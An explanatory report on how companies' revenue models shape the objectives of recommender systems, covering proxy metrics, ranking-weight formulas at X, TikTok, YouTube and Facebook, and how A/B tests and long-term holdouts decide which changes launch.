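# How commercial incentives shape what AI systems are built to optimise

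## Revenue models, metrics and objectives

Before engineers can train an AI system, they have to decide what counts as doing well and express it as an objective, a quantity that they train or tune the system to maximise. For a spam filter, the objective might be the share of messages it sorts correctly, and for a video app, the number of minutes people watch. Most of these engineers work for companies, which set targets they expect to bring in money, and the engineers build systems that help meet those targets. The way a company earns money can therefore affect what its software does, even if the word "revenue" never appears in the code.

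The longest record of this influence comes from recommender systems, software that selects and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook feed or the next video on YouTube. Chatbots are newer, but their makers also need revenue and face a similar choice about which answers to train for.

### Four ways to earn money

AI products earn money from advertising, sales commissions, subscriptions and fees that rise with use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns money in all four ways, and its accounts show when each kind of income comes in.

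Alphabet (2026) counts revenue from what it calls performance advertising when a user engages with the ad, and revenue from brand advertising when the ad appears or a user views it. An advertising business therefore grows if more people use its services, if each person sees or clicks more ads, or if advertisers pay more for each view or click. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% from a year earlier and the average price of a click rose 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Together these imply revenue growth of about 12%, which matches the search revenue growth reported in TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

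Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that in the same quarter it showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, at a 14% higher price per ad. Together these imply that ad revenue grew by about 25%. Total revenue grew by 26%, to $64.6 billion, a similar rate because almost all of it comes from advertising. Daily users of its apps rose by only 3%, to 3.64 billion, so the average user saw roughly 7% more ads. A company can show each user more ads by holding their attention for longer or by raising its ad load, the number of ads it shows per page, query or hour. Meta told investors that AI was bringing in extra advertising revenue through "stronger engagement, better recommendations, and more efficient monetization", but didn't quantify any of these.

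A company that charges commission earns more when people buy more, or buy more expensive things. Google, for example, takes a service fee when a developer sells an app through its Play store. A shop that sells its own stock can also steer customers towards the goods with the highest profit margins. De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, give Walmart as an example of a firm that might want to do this. They also warn that shoppers who notice the steering may lose trust and leave, so even a shop that cares only about profit has a reason to limit it.

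A subscriber pays the same fee whether they watch one film a month or thirty, so the firm needs people to join and not cancel. De Biasio and colleagues note that a subscription firm such as Netflix may still pursue engagement, because people who use a service a lot tend to keep it. A chatbot provider that charges a flat monthly fee, however, pays for the computing power used in every answer, so its most profitable subscribers are those who ask little but still renew.

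When a company charges per use, it earns more as its customers use more. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and AI models to businesses, charges many of its customers this way.

A company's mix of revenue sources can change quickly. Advertising made up 74% of Alphabet's revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 68% a year later, according to its own filing. By the third quarter of 2026 the share was 64%, or $82.0 billion of $127.6 billion, based on figures in ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). The share fell because Cloud revenue grew much faster than advertising revenue, which did not shrink. Cloud by then made up 24% of the total, and subscriptions, app-store fees and devices together made up 11%. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, earns money through consumer subscriptions and Cloud, but Alphabet's revenue table has no separate line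 for it. Other AI developers also combine revenue sources. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, now carries advertising alongside its paid plans.

### What a company can count

A recommender cannot use annual revenue directly to choose the next video. Engineers instead use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure, as exam marks do for what pupils have learnt. They must be able to record and predict the proxy for each video and each viewer. According to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers, platform staff and journalists, early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was valuable to the reader. But clickbait headlines can attract clicks to articles that readers do not find valuable.

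Companies also use clicks as a proxy for their own income, but clicks can be a poor proxy. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews tests of recommenders on live websites. In a Google News trial, a new method raised the click rate on recommended stories by around 30% among fairly active users, but those clicks came at the expense of other parts of the page, and total clicks on the site did not rise. At eBay, a new ranking method raised the click rate by only about 3%, while revenue rose 6%. Judging both changes by click rate alone would wrongly rank the Google News method above the eBay one.

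Engagement and retention are two broader measures that come up constantly. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. Retention measures whether people keep using the service, and companies often count it as daily or monthly active users.

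Engagement is a decent proxy for retention. The paper that makes this claim came out of a day-long workshop with 18 participants. Some of its claims rest on its authors' word, because several of them work for platforms and most of the platforms' evidence is private. But published evidence also supports the link between engagement and retention. Several platforms kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time on the service and came back less often.

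It is harder to say whether engagement is a good proxy for what people want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, such as buying crisps every week, from stated preferences, which people report when asked, such as telling a survey they would like to eat more vegetables. The two often differ online. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Neither kind of evidence settles what people want, because people buy on impulse and also give surveys the answers that make them look sensible.

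### Four meanings of "maximise"

Critics often say that a platform maximises engagement, and platforms often deny it, but the two sides may be talking about different things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company can have an objective. Explaining these levels requires two terms from product testing. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on an older or reduced version for a long time to measure the combined effect of its changes.

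| Level | What it is | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company target | A total that a team or the whole company tries to raise | Daily active users, revenue, quality (such as how often users see posts that break the rules) |
| Team target | The difference a team makes against a holdout, typically over 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch metric | The result of an A/B test, typically of one or two weeks, that informs the decision to launch a feature | Change in clicks, views or quality |
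| Ranking formula | The terms that give each item its score for each user | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

A company can make daily active users its main goal and judge its teams by that number every year, but the number will not appear in its ranking formula, because the formula scores posts one at a time and a single post has no number of daily active users. Engineers instead predict things about each post, such as the chance that a particular user will click on it, and give those predictions weights that they hope will bring people back. Finding the right weights is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that experiments are too slow and costly to try more than a few combinations, that observational data carry biases that are hard to remove, and that the industry has no agreed method.

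Revenue is an even clearer case because it appears only in the top row of the table, though these metrics are typical and some firms will differ. A company could truthfully say that its feed does not rank posts by revenue, even if it keeps or drops each term in the formula according to whether revenue goes up. The meaning of "maximise" in a given claim therefore depends on which level the claim refers to.

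The levels can also diverge because those closest to revenue are hard to measure. Netflix wants subscribers to renew, but, as Jannach and Jugovac explain, so few cancel anyway that it is difficult to attribute a difference in cancellations to a change in the recommender. Teams in that position have a practical reason to guide their decisions with a metric that changes faster.

### Why measured targets displace unmeasured ones

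In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is broader: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Ranking by clicks can weaken the link between clicks and reader satisfaction. Suppose that, at first, people mostly click on headlines of articles they are glad to have read, so a platform starts to rank by clicks. Publishers then have a reason to write headlines that get clicks whatever the article is like. Even if no publisher changed anything, the link would be weaker at the top of the ranking. It held for ordinary articles, but picking the most clickable out of millions favours those whose headlines are better than their contents.

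Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by thinking about pay. Imagine a worker with two tasks. The employer can measure one of them and cannot measure the other, so a bonus can only depend on the measured task. If the two compete for the worker's time, a bigger bonus buys more of the measured work and loses some of the unmeasured work. Let *B*₁ be the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, *B*₂ the value of an hour on the unmeasured one, and *k* the hours of unmeasured work that the worker gives up for each extra measured hour. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of uncertain pay, which lowers the answer further, the best bonus per measured hour is

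*B*₁ − *kB*₂.

If a measured hour is worth $10, an unmeasured hour is worth $8, and each measured hour displaces 0.75 of an unmeasured hour (*k* = 0.75), the employer should offer a bonus of $4 per measured hour rather than the full $10. If each measured hour displaces a full unmeasured hour that is worth at least as much, the employer should pay a flat salary with no bonus and trust the worker to do some of both.

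The parallel with a technology company is fairly close. A ranking team whose promotions depend on daily active users will spend its time raising that number and put off work that no dashboard records. But this result depends on the two tasks competing. Where one helps the other, a strong incentive for the measured task can, and sometimes does, bring more of both. Cunningham and colleagues find that giving weight to the quality of posts often raises retention in the long run, so a team that pursues long-run retention may also improve quality.

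### Telling an incentive from a technical limit or a mistake

A bad design choice by a profitable company is not necessarily the result of its revenue model. Most feeds give more weight to what users do than to what they say they want. One obvious explanation is that clicks and viewing time bring in advertising money.

The reliance on clicks also has a technical explanation. GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked its users in the 1990s to rate what they read, but most people would not bother with ratings, so designers of later systems turned to clicks and purchases. Surveys still have this problem, because companies can ask only a few users about a few items and must predict the other answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The people who first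 treated a click as proof of value may also well have made an honest mistake.

Partnership on AI pointed out that engagement dominates recommendations even at the BBC, a public-interest broadcaster. This counts against the idea that engagement ranking exists only to sell ads. It does not rule out other incentives, because a broadcaster that depends on public support has its own reasons to show that people use it.

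To blame the incentive with some confidence, one would want to know that the company had a workable alternative at the time. Surveys partly meet this condition, as five of the seven platforms at the Cunningham workshop were already using them. This weakens the technical excuse for ignoring surveys altogether, though not for giving them a small weight. One would also want to know that the decision-makers had seen evidence that the alternative was better for users, because otherwise a mistake remains the simpler explanation. The best evidence would be a record showing that the company tested the alternative, found that it did better for users but worse on a metric tied to income, and dropped it for that reason.

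Such records are rare outside leaks and court cases, so investigators often have to rely on weaker evidence. A company that made an honest mistake should correct it once it learns of the harm. Honest mistakes should also cost the company money about as often as they earn it, so a long run of errors that all raise revenue is suspicious. Comparisons also help, especially when a company changes how it earns money but keeps the same technology, or when two firms with similar technology earn money differently.

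If a company launches whatever raises a metric, and that metric tracks income, commercial incentives will shape the product even if nobody intends harm and every engineer is thinking only about the next test. The absence of a memo showing intent is therefore weak evidence that incentives didn't influence the product, and the company's rule for deciding what to launch is better evidence of whether they did.

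## How a company target becomes a ranking formula

Most large platforms turn a target such as more daily users into a ranking of posts by using a value model, a formula that combines several predictions about what a user will do with a post into one score. The company decides how much each action counts toward the score.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in much detail, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a post through the version that X released in 2025. When a user opens the feed, X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts that the user follows, and the software finds the rest with models of users' interests and interactions. Filters remove posts that are too old, that the user has already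 seen or that X has flagged as unsafe. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each post, among other actions. The software combines these predictions into a score for each post, sorts the posts from highest to lowest, and places advertisements among them.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability that the user will take the first action, such as liking the post, and *w*₁ is the weight the company gives to that action. The other terms work the same way. Actions that suggest annoyance, such as reporting a post, can have negative weights. Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of posts, because doubling every weight would double every score and leave the order unchanged.

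Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the predictions are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement. Engineers can check a forecast against what users later do, but they can't check whether a reply should count as much as ten likes until someone says what replies are supposed to be good for. According to Meta's public web page *Ranking and content*, Facebook aims to show people posts they find valuable, but someone has to choose a proxy for "valuable" before that aim can determine any weights.

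If the company's aim is retention, the weights should favour actions that correlate with users returning. The platform staff and researchers who met with Cunningham and colleagues thought that actions taking more time or effort, such as writing a long comment rather than a short one or adding text to a repost, are more strongly linked to retention. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have a reason to weight comments above likes. The evidence for this is mostly the participants' word. They also said that real formulas are messier than the simple sum, often with hundreds of extra terms, or with weights that change with the context.

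TikTok's formula, as far as outsiders know it, has the same form. In *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021), Ben Smith of the New York Times described an internal document that explained the system to non-technical staff with a simplified equation:

score = *P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

Each *P* is a probability, each *V* is the value TikTok gives to the action, and *E*(playtime) is the predicted time the user will watch. The company's stated goal in the document was to add daily users, and it had chosen retention and time spent as the measures to improve. Smith's article gave no numbers for the *V* terms, so readers could not tell how many likes counted as much as a minute of viewing.

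### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

The playtime term deals with a problem YouTube ran into earlier. Ranking by clicks rewards clickbait, because a video that viewers abandon after five seconds gets as much credit as one they watch to the end.

In 2012 YouTube changed its objective from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's own account that clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. The change also suited YouTube's advertising business, since people who watch for longer can see more ads. Viewers and the company may both have gained, so the switch is poor evidence that either motive alone drove it.

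In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained how they built watch time into the ranking model. They started from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event. The odds are the number of times the event happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Each time YouTube shows someone a video in a list, that showing becomes one training example, positive if the person clicks and negative if not. After *N* showings and *k* clicks, ordinary logistic regression would learn odds of *k*/(*N* − *k*).

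The engineers then changed how much each example counted. A negative example still counted once, but a positive example counted in proportion to the time that the person spent watching. If *T*₁ is the watch time after the first click, *T*₂ after the second and so on, the model learns

odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*).

They wanted the expected watch time per showing, which is the same total divided by *N*. Most people ignore most of the videos in a list, so *k* is small compared with *N*, and the two results are nearly equal.

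Suppose that YouTube shows a prank clip and a cookery lesson 1,000 times each. A hundred people click on the prank and watch for 30 seconds on average, while fifty click on the lesson and watch for 200 seconds. Ranking by clicks puts the prank first, with odds of 100/900, or 0.11, against 50/950, or 0.05, for the lesson. Weighting each click by watch time puts the lesson first, with 10,000/950, or 10.5, against 3,000/900, or 3.3, for the prank. The true averages are 10 seconds per showing for the lesson and 3 for the prank, so the weighted odds are about 5% too high for the lesson and 11% too high for the prank. The error grows with the click rate, and if half the people clicked, the weighted odds would be double the true average.

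Watch time is still a proxy, because people sometimes watch things they later wish they had skipped, and a padded video can collect more minutes than a concise one. YouTube later began asking some viewers what they thought of a video, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhe Zhao and colleagues at Google, describes a ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system combines these predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tune by hand.

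How much a survey prediction affects the ranking depends on its weight in the formula. With a tiny weight, it would only break ties between videos that people are equally likely to watch. The paper doesn't include the weights, so outsiders can't tell how many minutes of viewing YouTube would give up for a more satisfied viewer.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

More is public about how Facebook chose its weights, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, passed internal documents to the US financial regulator and to Congress in 2021. Metz used these documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an article for CNN, to describe how the company rebuilt its News Feed around a new metric. In late 2017 users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Facebook decided to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and staff had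 just over a month to decide how much a like should count relative to a comment.

Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. The answers suggested that people cared more about who responded to them than about how. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. This suggests that comments were given a high value partly because they kept their recipients posting. That is useful to a platform that needs posts, but it isn't quite what "meaningful" implies.

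For the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment of about five different words counted as significant. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The value for reactions was older than MSI. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* dates it to 2017 and explains that posts with many reactions tended to keep users engaged, which Facebook's business depended on.

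This example uses invented probabilities to show how much the points matter. Post A is pleasant and gets more likes than Post B, which gets more reactions and comments.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reaction | Chance of a comment | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1, 5 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.21 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.49 |

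With equal weights, A ranks first. With Facebook's weights, B scores more than twice as high as A, although the predictions about the user are the same. A comment is worth 30 points, so B's one-in-a-hundred chance of a comment contributes 0.30 of its 0.49 score. If B's interactions would be between strangers and A's carry no discount, the relationship multiplier cuts B's score to about 0.15 and A ranks first again.

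Facebook presented its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric as a change made for its users. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, told CNN in January 2018 that the company had been slightly overvaluing the time people spent on the platform and undervaluing their interactions with others. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that Mark Zuckerberg described the aim as more personal connection and less viral news and video. A spokeswoman later told Metz that the metric was based on considerable research, that Facebook had tested it three times before launch, and that it was not a "sea change" because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

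Facebook also had a commercial reason to adopt MSI. Interactions were falling, and Cameron and colleagues note that the company's filings have for years warned investors that revenue could suffer if users became less engaged. In November 2019, Facebook staff wrote that the metric had increased interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent in News Feed during 2018. Mosseri had said that Facebook overvalued time spent. None of this proves that he was insincere, because a feed with more friends in it could be both more pleasant and harder to stop using.

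Facebook's reaction when MSI hurt its other targets is better evidence of its priorities. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and they tried to recover the loss by relying less on MSI and showing more recommended videos. By the end of September Facebook was using a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI had stopped being an effective way to increase visits and that ranking public content would work better. If interaction with friends had been the goal in itself, a fall in Android users would have been an odd reason to give it less weight. Facebook still based its decision on the number of users, though it could fairly reply that people who leave have no interactions at all.

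### What staff learned about anger

Nieman Lab (2021), summarising the Washington Post's reporting, quotes one Facebook employee who asked whether giving reactions five times the value of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that, among posts linking to BuzzFeed, those with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this pattern in ways that harmed their readers.

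The following April, staff reported that political parties in several European countries had complained that MSI pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These accounts are self-reported, and parties have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own attack ads, but one would expect people to respond this way once they had worked out what the formula rewarded. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news.

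Facebook could push down individual posts by cutting the score of anything its systems judged to be bad. This often didn't work, because some posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

Facebook also lowered the weights. It had already cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and in 2020 it decided to cut it to zero. Metz quotes a proposal from that July whose writers had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence but were just as active, according to the documents that Nieman Lab describes. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to raise political posts in the feed.

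The 2021 change addressed the effect of comments on ranking, which the angry weight could not. Suppose every reaction to post B in the example above is angry. Setting the value of those reactions to zero lowers B's score from 0.49 to 0.34, which is still above A's 0.21 because B's comments count as much as before.

Profit alone doesn't easily explain the weight Facebook gave to angry reactions. Users stayed just as active after Facebook removed the weight, so the company had probably gained little from keeping it for three years. It is more likely that staff in 2017 mistook any strong reaction for a sign of interest, and that the company was slow to correct this because it thought the weight was good for business. Commercial incentives would then explain the delay better than the original choice.

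### The weights that X has published

X has come closest to showing its weights in public. In March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter, it released a formula that gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted as much as 150 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that negative feedback also had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

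X released a new version in January 2026, built around a model based on Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. This time it withheld the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. With an update in May, X (2026) described 15 actions that the model predicts, from likes and replies to pausing on a post, following its author or reporting it. The formula was still a weighted sum, but the description didn't include the weights.

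In August 2026 X published the weights again. Social Media Today reported the main ones from a Business Insider analysis, with some figures rounded. The right-hand column shows how many likes each weight equals.

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the link to a post | 20 | 40 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
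| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blocking the author | −31 | −62 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43 | −86 |
| Muting the author | −59 | −118 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

The penalties are large, but the formula multiplies them by probabilities that are usually tiny. If we score posts A and B again, counting comments as replies and ignoring the emoji reactions, which X doesn't have, B wins by 0.155 to 0.077 under the 2023 weights. Under the August weights, B's lead shrinks to 0.07 against 0.06. Adding a predicted one in 10,000 chance that the user will report B lowers B's score by 0.023, which puts A ahead.

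Social Media Today takes the large weight on copied links as a sign that X wants people to share its posts elsewhere. That would make commercial sense, since links on other sites and in private chats bring in visitors. But this is a guess about motive, and X could also have chosen the weight because people copy links to posts they really value.

The numbers have probably changed since August. In early December Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI model, put a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. He presented this as a tougher penalty, which it was compared with the week before, but it was milder than in August. One "not interested" offset 86 likes then and about 79 in December, because the weight on likes had risen faster than the penalty. These are one person's readings and may contain errors.

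Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. If X labels a post as fishing for replies, its ranking is supposed to ignore the post's predicted replies. This is a sensible answer to Goodhart's law, since users who learn that replies raise a post's ranking will write posts that beg for them. But the public code is missing one of the switches that would turn the labels on, so Mick couldn't confirm that X was using them.

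Li and Gao doubt that adjusting the weights can solve the deeper problem, because in a sum, enough of one action can always make up for a lack of another. Under the 2023 weights, a post that nobody was likely to answer could still rank well if enough people were likely to like or retweet it. Li and Gao classify likes and retweets as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. In their sample of posts about the 2024 US election, at the same level of total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable news sites, compared with 46% for posts linking to mainstream outlets.

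Their alternative is to multiply the score by a gate:

score = *S* × σ((*R* − θ) / *s*)

*S* is the ordinary weighted sum and *R* is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as *R* passes a threshold θ, and *s* sets how gradual the rise is. A post with few predicted replies therefore keeps only a fraction of its score, however many likes the model predicts. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's formula in a simulation and compared several rules. Changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it, while the gate reduced it considerably with no loss of engagement.

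If the result holds on a real platform, X could reduce the reach of unreliable sources at little commercial cost. However, Li and Gao measure the advantage relative to a rule that requires replies. On X, posts linking to unreliable sites received on average only a third as many views as posts linking to mainstream ones. It is also doubtful that replies are thoughtful, given what Facebook's researcher found about angry comment threads, and those threads would also satisfy a rule that requires replies.

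### What published code leaves out

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, noted that the 2023 release left out the data, the trained model, the list of inputs and important parameters. Without the trained model, a reader who knows that a reply is worth 13.5 still can't work out which posts the software predicts people will reply to.

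Bekavac and Mayer measured such gaps in the 2025 release, which runs to about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. At 13 points they reached something that X had not published, such as a model, a list of labels or a setting. In some places they could read the rule but not the number that X uses. For example, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that value on its own servers. In other places the code uses Grok to judge a post, and the public can't see Grok's instructions or how it reaches its answer. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

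They also found 36 references to settings in old code that the system no longer runs, which could easily mislead anyone searching the files. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

A later release, in August 2026, may have filled some of these gaps. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that it was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and that X let outside specialists review it beforehand. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use them to avoid detection. That risk is real, but withholding the systems leaves outsiders unable to check decisions that can remove a post from the feed whatever its score.

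Even a complete release would not explain why a company chose its weights. Facebook's reasons became public through leaked notes about surveys, product tests and Android users in India, and a company does not need to include such information in its code.

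## How experiments decide which change is kept

Engineers constantly propose changes to a ranking system, such as a new weight for comments or a better prediction of watch time, and the company keeps only some of them. It usually chooses by A/B test, which shows the new version to a random group of users and the current version to another. The two groups are alike on average, so a difference between them that is too big to be luck must come from the change. Companies can test two versions of a chatbot in the same way.

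A/B testing is a form of selection. An engineer may propose a change for any reason, including a wish to treat users better, but the company is likely to keep it only if it does well on the launch metric. Over many rounds, the product comes to suit the metric. If a video app launches 50 changes in a year and each raises viewing by 0.1%, viewing rises by about 5%, although no viewer could have noticed any single change.

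### Short tests for long goals

A platform with over 10 million monthly users runs between 10,000 and more than 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on a day-long workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. Social media companies can sometimes learn enough in under a week, while travel sites have to wait for people to book trips.

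The participants all agreed that companies care most about business results over a quarter or a year, and that typical tests end too soon to show them. Longer tests delay the launch, require engineers to maintain both versions, and keep some users on the worse version for longer. At least seven platforms run some single-feature tests for three months or more, but few have many such tests.

Daily active users, a common company target, respond particularly slowly. On social media, the participants said, a change to the ranking takes about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on that number. Suppose that each further month closes half of the remaining gap. The share of the effect that is visible after *t* days is then

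1 − 2^(−*t*/30).

A one-week test would measure about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%. An eventual gain of 1% would appear as 0.15% after a week, which analysts could easily mistake for a random difference between the groups.

Companies therefore judge most changes by a launch metric that moves sooner. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), by Winston Chou and colleagues, describes how Netflix chose one. The team compared its existing launch metric with a challenger that combined several short-term measures. They took 123 past tests of changes meant to raise engagement, such as improvements to the recommendations. For each candidate launch rule, they estimated how much their long-term goal, which they call the north star metric, would have gained if Netflix had followed that rule throughout. The challenger did better than the old metric,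 and Netflix adopted it and later computed it for 257 tests.

The team carefully chose the new metric for how well it served the north star. If the north star leaves something out, such as whether people sleep enough, this comparison doesn't count whether a launch metric protects it. Staff can still consider such things when they decide on a launch, and the workshop participants said that test results are only one of several inputs.

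### How often a short test misleads

Most participants thought that a change rarely looks good in a short test but turns out to be bad in the long run, or the reverse. Sigerson and colleagues cite Microsoft researchers who could not find a single test in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The size of an effect changes more often. When Pinterest tested badges, the small markers that show something new is waiting, the number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

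*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts based on the first 14 days with the results at 63 days in 200 Netflix tests, which covered 1,098 groups of users. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But the forecasts identified as few as 65% of the changes that were worth launching based on the 63-day results.

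Both figures can be true if most changes have no clear effect, because the early forecast can easily get those right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes deserve a launch. If the forecast misses 35 of them and wrongly approves 15 others, it is right about 950 of the 1,000, or 95%, but Netflix rejects more than a third of its good ideas. And 63 days is only two months, so the study could not have caught a reversal that takes a year.

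Nobody has good systematic evidence about longer periods. Teams tend to stop tests that go very badly or very well, so the tests that run for a year are an unusual sample. The claim that reversals are rare therefore depends a good deal on the word of people whose job is to run short tests, though they are also best placed to know.

The participants named three areas where reversals are more common. One is heavy monetisation in games, where a company can squeeze more money out of players this month and lose them the next. Another is pricing. Airbnb, for example, found that a short price test can point the wrong way because of how far ahead guests book. The third is content quality, where Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases:

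| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed several quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users | Impressions (posts shown) up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the notifications it judged relevant | Less time spent at first | More time spent than in the control group after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above that of a holdout |
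| Bing deliberately gave some users less relevant search results | Users put more effort into rewording their searches | Users came back less often |

A company that decided within the first few weeks would probably have got Facebook's and YouTube's changes wrong, dropping the quality terms, keeping the extra notifications and restoring the trashy videos. The terms that mattered most in Facebook's holdout were those against clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to carry advertising. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, but readers' disappointment builds up over many visits.

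Companies choose which of these results to make public, and results showing that quality helps the business are good publicity. The participants also thought that published research makes reversals seem more common than they are, because reversals are interesting. Facebook's holdout is harder to dismiss as publicity, because the first-month figure comes from an internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

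A better early metric helps, at least until a team learns to game it. One participant imagined a company noticing that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60 as well. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that would give nobody a reason to still be active on day 60.

### More ads now, fewer clicks later

A short test of ad load is especially likely to mislead, because people almost always click on more ads at first when a search engine shows more of them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google measured the later effects. They studied "ads blindness", which develops when people learn to ignore ads, and its opposite, "sightedness".

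Running a test for several months isn't enough to measure this learning. Clicks per ad may differ between the groups simply because one group sees more ads, and the size of that immediate difference varies with the seasons and with other changes to the product. Google therefore finished the test by showing both groups identical pages, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learnt earlier.

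This method gives no answer until the test is over, so the team added a daily comparison. Each day they showed the extra ads to a new random set of browsers, for that day only. These people saw the same pages as the long-term test group but had seen the normal number of ads in the previous months. The difference between the two groups each day therefore showed how much the long-term group had learnt by then.

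The team followed ten changes to ad load and ad ranking in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) explain in their summary of the research, *Focus on the Long-Term*, that the direction depended on the ads people had already seen or clicked. People became more willing to click after relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after poor ads.

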